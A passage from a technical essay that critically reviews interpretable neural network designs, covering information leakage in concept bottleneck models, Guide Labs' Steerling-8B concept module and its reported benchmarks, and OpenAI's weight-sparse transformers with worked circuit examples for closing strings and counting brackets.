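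Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that such leakage is benign, and that it's unclear in what sense the more accurate model is less interpretable. The intervention results are good evidence that the predictor uses the concepts. The weight comparison is less convincing, because 500 small weights can easily add up to more than five large ones. The unlabelled units also seem to matter a great deal, since adding them raised accuracy by almost 26 percentage points.

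Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems to confuse explaining the model's answer with explaining what species the bird really is. If a model uses only 22 concept values, those values fully explain its answer, even when the answer is wrong because the list is too short. With the side channel, a person loses part of that explanation but gets many more correct answers. This is probably a good trade for sorting holiday photographs, but a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis might prefer the less accurate model.

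### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced with several colleagues, put the extra information inside the concepts. The encoder computes two lists of numbers for each concept from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. The predictor receives a mixture:

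p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

Suppose v⁺ for "black wings" is (1, 0.2) on the first species and (1, 0.8) on the second. If p = 1 for both, a person sees the same answer for each, but the predictor can use the second number to tell the species apart. Intervening sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two lists. Confirming that the wings are black therefore leaves the 0.2 or 0.8 in place, whereas the same correction removed the useful difference between 0.91 and 0.97 in the original example. Training also includes random interventions, so the predictor learns to respond to them.

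Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero report accuracy that matches or beats ordinary networks, and larger gains from interventions than in standard bottleneck models. But p, the number a person can read, no longer describes everything the predictor receives under a concept's name. The gains from interventions also may not hold for new images that differ from the training data, where Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can severely weaken interventions.

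### Penalties on extra information

Another approach keeps soft values but penalizes any information they carry beyond the concept. An ordinary bottleneck model learns to predict each concept from its unit, which ensures that the unit contains the concept but doesn't keep other information out. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a prediction in the opposite direction, from the recorded concept to the unit's value.

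The two black-winged species have the same recorded concept, so they must get the same prediction. If the species are equally common, the best prediction is 0.94, which misses both 0.91 and 0.97 by 0.03. Training can reduce this error only by moving the two values closer together, which removes the leak. A strong enough penalty would leave one value for yes and another for no. The model would then depend on the quality of its concept list as much as a model with hard concepts does.

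*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related penalty on the information that flows from the input into the concepts. The researchers found less leakage, even after they removed many of the concepts, and higher accuracy on both concepts and labels than existing methods. The higher accuracy is possible if the discarded information was mostly noise, but it would be surprising if the list of concepts had important gaps.

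### The linearity problem

None of these remedies prevents the linearity problem, in which a linear predictor bypasses concept scores that are themselves linear. Suppose an image embedding has two numbers, a and b, and the best score for "zebra" is 3a + b. A designer defines "stripes" as a + b and "hooves" as a − b. The predictor can recover the best score as

2 × stripes + 1 × hooves = 3a + b

Now replace the two concepts with meaningless strings, "yeoxs" for a and "mdacdbud" for a + 2b. The predictor simply changes its weights:

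2.5 × yeoxs + 0.5 × mdacdbud = 3a + b

The predictions are identical. The same method works for embeddings of any length if enough concepts point in different directions. Tapli and colleagues point out that several influential designs have this structure, including the label-free models of Oikarinen and colleagues.

One test of leakage used bottlenecks for 100 ImageNet categories, built from three lists: relevant concepts written by GPT-3, words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, and 2,500 random strings of letters. Linear models using the Roman law words or the random strings still exceeded 85% accuracy.

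The fix that was tested puts a ReLU between two linear layers inside the concept encoder, although the abstract describes it as a nonlinear layer between the concepts and the classifier. The ReLU prevents the encoder and predictor from reducing to a single linear step. With this change, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when the concepts were irrelevant, and it varied more between training runs.

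The choice of concepts now matters, though perhaps less than it should. The version with relevant concepts reached about 85% accuracy, which implies roughly 60% with irrelevant ones, while guessing among 100 categories would give 1%. The ReLU prevents the algebraic shortcut, but scores for meaningless strings evidently still contain a lot of information about the image.

The nonlinear version is also less accurate than a linear classifier without concepts, which got 91.3%. Training the predictor partly on that classifier's outputs raised the bottleneck's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%. This changes only the predictor, so the improvement must come from better use of the existing concept scores, and some of the information it uses may be leakage. Tapli and colleagues agree that these models need further checks for leakage.

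They also propose a way to screen a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 most active concepts and calculate how evenly the activation spreads across them. On the ImageNet categories, the activation for relevant concepts was as spread out as if about 39 concepts were equally active, compared with 90 for Roman law terms and 96 for random strings. On birds the gap was much smaller, with about 74 for relevant concepts, 89 for Roman law terms and 95 for random strings. This can help reject a bad list, but it doesn't measure leakage in the finished model.

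### Measuring leakage

Most leakage scores compare the encoder's concept values with the recorded ones. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses concept-task leakage, or CTL, which for a single concept is

CTL = max(0, (I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)) / H(Y))

Here H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the label, which is 1 bit for the two black-winged species. The encoder's value gives 1 bit of information about the label and the recorded value gives 0, so CTL is 1. After the encoder's value is rounded, CTL is 0. Similarly, interconcept leakage (ICL) measures how much more information the encoder's values for two concepts give about each other than the recorded values do.

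Debole, Barbiero and colleagues propose a different score, LEAK, in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). It starts from the concepts least related to the label and checks whether their learned values predict the label better than their true values do, which would suggest leakage. Their example is a unit called "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify someone as male.

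These quantities are hard to estimate from limited data, especially when a concept is represented by a long list of numbers. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested another information-based measure on artificial data and found that its stability depended on which classifier they used for the estimate. Their tests beyond fully artificial data were preliminary.

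The scores can disagree because they don't all measure the same thing. The example with black wings has maximum CTL but only one concept, so there is no pair for ICL to compare. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* relies on two other scores, OIS and NIS, which measure information about one concept in the units for others, so low values don't rule out leakage about the label. The researchers who introduced CTL and ICL also consider them more reliable than the earlier scores.

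*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL and ICL for four designs, each trained once. ProbCBM represents a concept as a probability distribution. ECBM, an energy-based design, scores how well inputs, concepts and labels fit together.

| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

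The two scores rank the designs in the same order, which is mildly reassuring, although a single training run is not much evidence. But the best score can be misleading. ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept values contain little extra information. Replacing the concepts with random strings, as Tapli and colleagues did, would be a better test of such a model, since its accuracy should barely change.

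## Concept layers in language models

A concept layer in a bird classifier supports one choice among 200 species, while a language model chooses every token it writes from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. After "She poured the coffee into a", the concept "hot drinks" favours "cup", "mug" and "flask" about equally. The right word may depend on grammar, on the author's habits or on what "she" was holding two pages earlier. No short list of concepts covers everything that can affect the next word, so a model that could use only such a list would write badly.

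Text classification is much easier, because the answer is one of a few labels. For generation, designers have added a side channel.

### Classifying text

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) converted existing language models into bottleneck models for both tasks. For classification, they started from RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019. ChatGPT listed concepts for each class, for a total of 208 to 476 per dataset. A sentence embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, then scored how similar each concept was to each training text. One dataset has 560,000 texts and 476 concepts, so asking a language model about every pair would have required 266,560,000 queries. Scoring the pairs with embeddings took about 1.6 hours.

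Training then worked much as in the label-free image models, with a sparse linear predictor on top of a concept layer that learned to reproduce these scores.

Scores based on embedding similarity can be wrong, so the researchers also tried correcting them before training. ChatGPT had written each concept for a particular class, and the correction set that concept's score to 0 for any text from a different class.

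| Dataset | Classes | Bottleneck, raw scores | Bottleneck, corrected scores | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 4 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With RoBERTa and corrected scores, the bottleneck came within 0.6 percentage points of the unrestricted model on every dataset and slightly beat it on two.

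However, the correction puts information about the correct label into the concept scores. Suppose a negative film review praises the acting, and "superb acting" is on ChatGPT's list of concepts for positive reviews. The correction changes the score for "superb acting" to 0, although the review mentions it. The unit then learns something closer to "superb acting in a film the reviewer liked", which is a form of leakage. This leakage probably accounts for some of the average gain of about 3.5 points.

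Sun and colleagues also asked people to rate the models' explanations, and report an average rating 1.5 times that of earlier designs. In one task, people saw the texts that activated a unit most strongly and judged whether they matched its name. This task would probably miss the problem with "superb acting", because glowing reviews would activate that unit most strongly.

### A channel for everything else

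For text generation, the model has an unsupervised channel beside the concept layer and uses both to score every possible next token. The concept layer might represent whether a review is positive or negative, while the channel carries the review's grammar and subject matter.

The channel could also carry the sentiment, in which case the model would keep writing negative text even after someone switched off the "negative" unit. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this. A classifier learns to recover the concepts from the channel, while the channel learns to make the classifier fail. If the classifier can tell positive from negative reviews 90% of the time, training changes the channel to push that figure towards 50%, which is chance. A more powerful classifier might still find the sentiment.

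Sun and colleagues report that the resulting models match standard ones and let users steer the output. They also built a chatbot that detects toxic queries. But their concepts are broad. For news, they are world, sport, business and technology, and "sport" can't explain why a model wrote "striker" instead of "goalkeeper". Most such choices have to depend on the channel, which nobody can interpret.

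### Steerling-8B's concept module

The company Guide Labs has built a language model with about 8 billion weights, whose main feature is a much longer list of 33,732 labelled concepts. The company describes the model in *Steerling-8B* (2026), an announcement from February, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June. All the results below are the company's own, but it has released the base model's weights, so other researchers can check them.

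Steerling is a diffusion language model. In training, it learns to fill in tokens that have been replaced with a special marker. To write, it fills in a block of up to 64 hidden tokens over several steps, then moves on to the next block.

The concept module comes after the last of the 32 transformer layers. At that point, each token position has a hidden state, h, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would compute a score for every token in the vocabulary directly from h. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

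h = k̂ + û + ε

To get k̂, the module computes a probability for each labelled concept, multiplies it by the concept's embedding (a learned list of 4,096 numbers) and adds up the results. It computes û in the same way from 101,196 discovered concepts, which are unlabelled concepts the model forms during training. The remainder, ε, is what is left of h after subtracting k̂ and û.

The output layer is linear, so the score of each token splits into the same three parts. Suppose h is (2, 1.2). The labelled concept "investing" has probability 0.9 and embedding (2, 0), so k̂ is (1.8, 0). A discovered concept has probability 0.5 and embedding (0, 2), so û is (0, 1). This leaves (0.2, 0.2) for ε. If the output weights for "stock" are (3, 1), its score is

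5.4 (labelled) + 1.0 (discovered) + 0.8 (remainder) = 7.2

The sum is exact only because ε is defined as whatever is missing. If the module had given "investing" a probability of 0.45, the labelled part would have been 2.7, the remainder 3.5, and the total still 7.2. Anyone could split any network's hidden state this way, using any concepts. The split is informative only if training ties the concepts to their labels and keeps the remainder small.

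### Labels and losses

Guide Labs automated the labelling of its training text because a trillion tokens are too many to label by hand. It used a language model to write short tags for 44 million passages, grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then labelled the whole training text with the resulting concepts.

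To check the names, the company showed people the words most characteristic of each concept's passages, and they found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, they rated how well different names fit. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. This is fairly good evidence that the names suit the passages, but it doesn't test the units inside Steerling.

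Training combines four losses. The first is the ordinary error in predicting hidden tokens. The second compares the concept probabilities with the labels, which apply to whole passages and not to individual tokens. It therefore uses the probability that a concept appears at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

For a passage of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784. One token with a high probability is enough to satisfy a label. The third loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the correct labelled concepts. The last loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û so that they don't carry the same information.

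Two further measures during training are meant to make the model rely on its concepts. The first randomly drops some of ε so the model can't depend on it too heavily. The second replaces the predicted concepts with the recorded ones, always at first and later half the time, much as independent training does in image models. When Guide Labs phased out this replacement early in a smaller model, the model predicted text just as accurately, but its concepts' embeddings matched their names less closely. A language model's rating of the match fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5.

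Steerling receives no recorded concepts when it is in use, so the company phased out the replacement during the last 150 billion tokens of training. The final match was 3.77.

### How much the concepts carry

In the "stock" example, labelled and discovered concepts together supply 6.4 of the 7.2 points, or 89%. Steerling's average on text outside its training data is 87.6% according to the June report, and over 84% according to the February announcement.

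Neither figure measures the share that passes through labelled concepts, which is only 75% in the example. A model could reach 87.6% even if almost everything passed through discovered concepts that nobody has named. The finished model does use these discovered concepts sparsely, with at most 128 of them and 32 labelled ones at each position.

The calculation also ignores signs. If the labelled concepts add 10 to a score, the discovered concepts subtract 9, and the remainder adds 1, the final score is 2. The formula puts the concepts' share at 19/20, or 95%, even though removing the remainder would halve the score.

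Removing parts of the model gives more direct evidence. Guide Labs reports that dropping ε from the finished Steerling model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the company trained a smaller model without ε from the start, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would give 25%. Guide Labs kept ε for this reason. The two results are compatible because Steerling had been trained to work with parts of ε missing.

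Neither experiment shows what the labelled concepts do, because both leave the discovered concepts in place. Switching off k̂ and û separately would be more informative, and Tapli and colleagues' test with random strings would also help.

### Steering

Steering a language model means pushing its text towards or away from a concept. To steer Steerling towards a concept, users add the concept's rescaled embedding to the hidden states in every layer from a chosen one onwards. To suppress a concept, they subtract the embedding and also lower the scores of the tokens that the concept makes more likely.

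This worked poorly at first. Guide Labs tested 72 concepts at the end of the main training run. A language model rated the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so it is low if either one is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
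| Steering, before extra training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

At first, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed the model toward them. Guide Labs concluded that the model had no way to respond to concepts added in this way because its training had never included such additions. It then ran four short extra training phases, in which the model had to activate the added concept and produce words associated with it.

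Steering improved, but its combined score was still no higher than the earlier model's score with an ordinary prompt. Steering expressed the concept more strongly, while prompting produced much better text.

These results are weak evidence that the concept module controls the output. The added direction passes through the model's ordinary layers before it reaches the module, and the model needed special training to respond to it properly. A cleaner test would be to change a concept's probability inside the module while holding ε fixed.

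### Benchmark scores

Steerling was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, 1.2 trillion in the main run and 150 billion in a second stage with more mathematics and code. Guide Labs compares it on seven benchmarks with six open models of similar size released between 2023 and 2025. The table includes two of these benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

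| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The company estimates that the other six models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power as Steerling. It says Steerling scores within about 10% of their average, which is roughly right, since they average 57.8, about 6 points more. But Steerling is almost 16 points behind OLMo 2. Steerling leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 in the second stage. On the other six benchmarks, it averages 52.9, below LLaMA2 at 54.0 and DeepSeek at 54.6.

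The models also differ in training data and design, and their scores were reported by their own developers. The table therefore can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, which would require training the same network with and without the module.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, made this comparison for Guide Labs at three model sizes. They tested both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models. On a logarithmic plot of error against training compute, the lines for models with and without the module were nearly parallel, and the concept models were slightly worse. They called this a "fixed tax", meaning a small gap that stays about the same as models grow, and measured it in both prediction loss and average error on five benchmarks. Their description of the module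 has no remainder ε, so the results may not apply exactly to Steerling.

The June report used a more careful method. For each of several compute budgets, Guide Labs trained models of four to six sizes and found the lowest loss that the budget could buy. It then fitted a curve to these losses:

L = a × C^b

Here L is the lowest loss, C is the compute, and a and b are fitted constants. A more negative b means the loss falls faster.

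| Model family | b without the module | b with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

For next-token models, ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 13% without the concept module and 15% with it. Guide Labs doesn't conclude from this that the module's effect on loss shrinks as models grow, because the concept library is the same size in every model. The module makes up 89% of the weights in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling, so small concept models do unusually badly, which exaggerates the improvement from added compute.

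The company instead describes the effect as a small, fixed offset in the exponents, which differs from the December claim of a constant penalty. The offset is also less consistent for the best model size. The exponent for how fast that size should grow with compute rose from 0.528 to 0.621 in next-token models but fell from 0.632 to 0.503 in diffusion models.

The report refers to three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50. The budgets for models with and without the module overlap only from about 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ operations. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times the largest of these budgets. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The forecast is reasonably accurate for such a large extrapolation, but it doesn't show how Steerling compares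 with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text.

### Does interpretability improve with scale?

The June report also claims that models become more interpretable as they become more capable. Guide Labs tracked four measures, and all improved with compute in both families. It then used the small diffusion models to predict Steerling's results.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted | Measured |
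|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between k̂ and û | Lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Share through all concepts | Higher | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Match between embeddings and names (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The December post had found that concept detection stayed about the same as models grew. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the post measured how well the module ranked passages with a concept above those without it, while the June report measured the error in the probabilities.

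Guide Labs' August 2026 post *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models were mainly better at detecting concepts and keeping k̂ and û apart, while more data mainly improved the match between embeddings and names. Curves using both size and data explained 62% to 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49% to 75% for curves using compute alone. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the new formula has five adjustable numbers instead of three.

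The improvement in the first three measures is not very surprising, because training directly rewards detecting concepts, separating k̂ from û and leaving little in the remainder, and larger models usually get better at whatever they train on. The match between embeddings and names is more informative because none of the four main losses trains it directly. To measure it, a language model checks whether the tokens that a concept's embedding most favours suit the concept's name.

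The measures did not always improve with more training. Dependence between k̂ and û rose sharply in the last third of Steerling's main run, which Guide Labs attributes to hiding too many tokens and relying more on predicted concepts. None of the four measures tests for leakage. They support the claim that this concept module works better in larger models, which is much narrower than the claim that larger models are easier to understand.

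### The layers before the module

The main objection to the design is that everything before the concept layer remains opaque, which in Steerling means all 32 transformer layers. The same objection applies to image bottlenecks.

In an example from Guide Labs, someone asks Steerling whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises spreading the risk. The concepts that contribute most to part of its answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address", which describe the answer's topic and style. An answer that recommended buying the one stock might well use the same concepts, so the list doesn't explain why Steerling advised against it.

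The company offers two other kinds of explanation. One estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the output by gradually changing the input from the marker for a hidden token to the actual word. The marker is a sensible baseline for Steerling because it appeared throughout the model's training. This method can show that "all" and "savings" affected the output, but not how the model combined them.

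The other method finds training passages that resemble the output. The February announcement describes these as the training data that "drove the output", but the June report says the method doesn't establish that they influenced it.

Guide Labs accepts the limit on what the module can show. It defines inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to a score, and doesn't claim that people can understand the entire model. By that definition, the objection is more a reason not to expect too much of the module than a flaw in it. Making the earlier layers readable would require constraining them too, for example by removing most of their connections.

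## Weight-sparse transformers

Steerling adds a readable module after 32 opaque layers. A weight-sparse transformer instead keeps most of the connections in every layer at exactly zero. Its units have no names, but people have far fewer connections to trace when working out what each one does.

### Four meanings of "sparse"

Engineers use "sparse transformer" for several designs. With sparse attention, each token receives information from only some of the earlier tokens, for example the last 100 out of 1,000. In a mixture of experts, each layer has several MLPs, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. With activation sparsity, few neurons are active on any one input, though different neurons may be active on the next. Weight sparsity removes the same connections for every input.

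Unlike mixture-of-experts routing or sparse activations, weight sparsity limits how many connections a person has to trace. A mixture of experts that uses two of its eight MLPs for a token leaves three quarters of the MLP weights unused, but almost all of those weights are nonzero, and another token may use them. A neuron that is active on only 1% of tokens can still have thousands of inputs.

### Training with most weights at zero

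Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI and described them in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code written by other language models. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels, for each token.

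Each training step starts with the usual small adjustment to every weight. The method then keeps the entries furthest from zero in each weight matrix (the table of weights between two sets of units) and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix contains 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 after the adjustment, and the limit is two nonzero entries, it becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7.

Training still updates weights that are at zero, and a zero weight becomes nonzero again if an update makes it larger than a surviving weight. Training therefore selects the connections as well as their strengths. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, including the matrices that convert tokens into channels and channels into next-token scores.

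The model starts dense. The limit on nonzero weights then tightens steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, which end up with about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. The researchers also try to leave each neuron at least four connections, since neurons with fewer may stop doing anything useful.

Weight-sparse transformers also restrict activations, but much less strictly than weights. At several points in each layer, the model keeps only the quarter of the activations furthest from zero. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between accuracy and readability, but too much made it worse.

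The model keeps one dense part, a table of how much each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the 0.9 million nonzero weights in the sparsest models. The table affects predictions without going through the sparse layers, but it is easy to read because each entry concerns just two tokens.

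### Why few connections discourage superposition

Superposition saves channels but uses many connections. Suppose a model spreads one feature over 100 channels, and three neurons in later layers read it. Writing the feature takes 100 nonzero weights and reading it takes 300, compared with one and three if the feature has its own channel. A limit of 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 therefore strongly favors dedicated channels. The model then needs more channels, but most of the added weights are zero.

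Sparsity also gives individual channels a meaning they lack in a dense model, so it makes sense to inspect them one at a time. Rotating the residual stream is harmless in a dense model, but in a sparse one it would mix the channels and make most of the zero weights nonzero, which the limit on nonzero weights forbids.

The models behave roughly as this argument predicts. Leo Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights made residual stream activations more concentrated, with most values near zero and a few large ones, as we would expect if channels stood for specific properties that are usually absent. But some superposition remained in the more complex tasks, where a concept was often spread over several units that also had other functions, although less than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful, or that much wider models might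 remove it.

### Cutting a model down to one task

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple Python tasks. In each, the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For example, it must decide whether a file name calls for opening the file to read or to write, whether a loop needs `range` or `enumerate`, or whether a string should end with a single or double quote.

The researchers then look for the smallest part of the model that can still do the task. They can remove nodes, which are single neurons, single channels inside attention modules, and the points where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. Edges are the nonzero weights that connect nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

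Each node gets a switch, controlled by an adjustable number between −1 and 1. Above zero, the node works normally. Otherwise the method mean-ablates it, using its average over the training text. The model's own weights don't change. A training run adjusts only the switches, to minimise

task error + c × (number of nodes left on)

Suppose c is 0.0001. If switching off a node raises the task error by 0.00005, the total falls and the method removes the node. If the error rises by 0.001, the node stays. A tiny change in a switch's number usually has no effect, so training has no slope to follow. The method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

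Afterwards, a search finds how many nodes the circuit needs to reach a target loss of 0.15, which is the loss of a model that always gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The switches have the same settings at every token and on every prompt, so a circuit has to work for the whole task, not just one example.

The procedure takes a lot of tuning, with 256 pruning runs for each pair of model and task. The researchers also rescale and shift the pruned model's final scores, because its probabilities are often too high or too low. They were unsure whether this adjustment is justified in general.

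### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one. Given `print("circuits`, the model should continue with `")`, whereas `print('circuits` needs `')`. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in four steps:

1. The opening token activates one of two residual channels, depending on the type of quote.
2. In the first layer, one neuron detects double quotes and another detects single quotes. Both write to two further channels. One channel is positive after either type of quote, roughly the sum of the two detectors. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, roughly their difference.
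3. Much later, in layer 10, an attention head finds the opening quote and copies its type to the current token.
4. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing token.

The third step uses an attention head, which computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at each token so far. Multiplying the query by a key gives a match score. The head turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, with each share proportional to e raised to its score, and then averages the values using those shares.

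In this circuit, the key comes from the channel that detects any quote, and the value comes from the channel for the quote's type. Suppose the match score is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. Since e⁶ is about 403, the opening quote gets 403/412, or 98%, of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head's output is about +0.98 for a double quote and −0.98 for a single quote.

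Of the nine connections, two lead into the neurons, four lead from the neurons to the next two channels, two lead from those channels into the attention head, and one leads out of the head.

Leo Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions by replacing activations by hand, and are confident that the descriptions capture how the model closes strings on their task. They treat the query as a constant, an assumption they also tested on ordinary code. Fixing the query raised loss by less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero, so the simplification is good but not perfect.

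The channel that receives the copied quote type also keeps its meaning in ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this example because it was unusually clean, and other nodes have less consistent meanings.

The two neurons and the attention head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Someone could plausibly inspect all 41 and find this circuit without knowing the task in advance. That would be nearly impossible in a dense network, where a single neuron may have thousands of connections.

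### Counting brackets

In another task, the model must close a list with either `]` or `]]`. A flat list such as `[5, 3` needs one bracket, while the last row of a nested list, such as `[[5, 3`, needs two.

The circuit first marks every opening bracket. An attention head in layer 2 then averages these marks, because its query is almost zero and it therefore attends to every token equally. The researchers call this average the nesting depth, although in the simplified circuit it is the density of opening brackets, or the number per token.

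A head in layer 4 turns the density into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the density as its query. It also has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens for attention but contributes no value. When the density is low, the sink receives most of the attention, so the head's output is small. At high density, the tokens receive most of it, and the output favours `]]`.

In this made-up example, every token has the same match score, equal to 100 times the density, and the sink has a score of 10.

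| Code so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Density | Attention on tokens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 12% | `]` |
| Nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 95% | `]]` |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 95% | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 21% | `]` (wrong) |

Both mistakes happen because the circuit uses an average. An extra bracket anywhere earlier in the code raises the density, and a long list lowers it. Leo Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then produced them in the model. When they put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list, the model predicted `]]`. When they lengthened nested lists to as many as about 70 elements, the density signal fell and the unpruned model began to predict `]`.

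These predictions are better evidence for the circuit than its low loss on the original task. Pruning selects nodes that do that task well, so a low loss is partly guaranteed, but it didn't use misleading comments or very long lists. Dense models of similar ability also make the long-list mistake. They may average brackets too, but long lists could be difficult for other reasons.

This circuit is much less tidy than the string circuit. The researchers describe it with 7 nodes and 4 edges, but only after removing parts by hand and rescaling others to compensate. For example, a head in layer 3 also writes to the density channel. Removing its contribution raised the loss by 0.004, while replacing it with a scaled copy of the layer 2 signal raised the loss by only 0.0007, so they concluded that the head mostly amplifies that signal.

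The six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers are "reasonably confident" in their account and think it would be hard to trace the circuit without knowing the task.

Another circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and copies the type to the new position. The channels involved have 100 connections to the rest of the network. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* publishes the weights of the model that contains the bracket and variable circuits, so anyone can check these explanations.

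Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day. The team had picked them because they looked simple, so they are probably among the easiest of the 20 to explain.

### How much smaller the circuits are

The main comparison, across all 20 tasks, used a sparse and a dense model with equal loss on ordinary code. The researchers pruned both models for each task and compared the number of edges left. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The researchers averaged circuit sizes across tasks using the geometric mean, so that a single huge circuit wouldn't dominate the result. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100.

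They also ran the reverse test. When they ablated a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the sparse model intact, performance on the task became much worse. The circuits are therefore necessary as well as sufficient, at least when ablation replaces a node's activation with its average.

Part of the 16-fold difference arises because circuit size is measured in edges. If ten nodes feed another ten in a dense model, the circuit has 100 edges, because every pair is connected. The same number of nodes in a sparse model might have 15 edges. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to follow, but the edge count doesn't show whether the sparse model uses fewer units.

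In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated this work on simple English stories, but measured circuit size by counting nodes instead. The sparse models still had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, though Drori doubts that pruned circuits match what the full model computes.

The nine-edge string circuit is unusually small. When Leo Gao and colleagues compared sparse models of different sizes, the average circuit had roughly 500 to 4,000 edges, depending on the model. Even a 500-edge circuit would be hard to understand as a whole, although its task is only to choose between two tokens.

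### Capability against circuit size

The researchers measured a model's capability by its loss on ordinary code, and its interpretability by the average number of edges in its circuits. They varied the number of nonzero weights from 0.9 million to 14.8 million, and the total number of weights from about 7 million to 1.9 billion.

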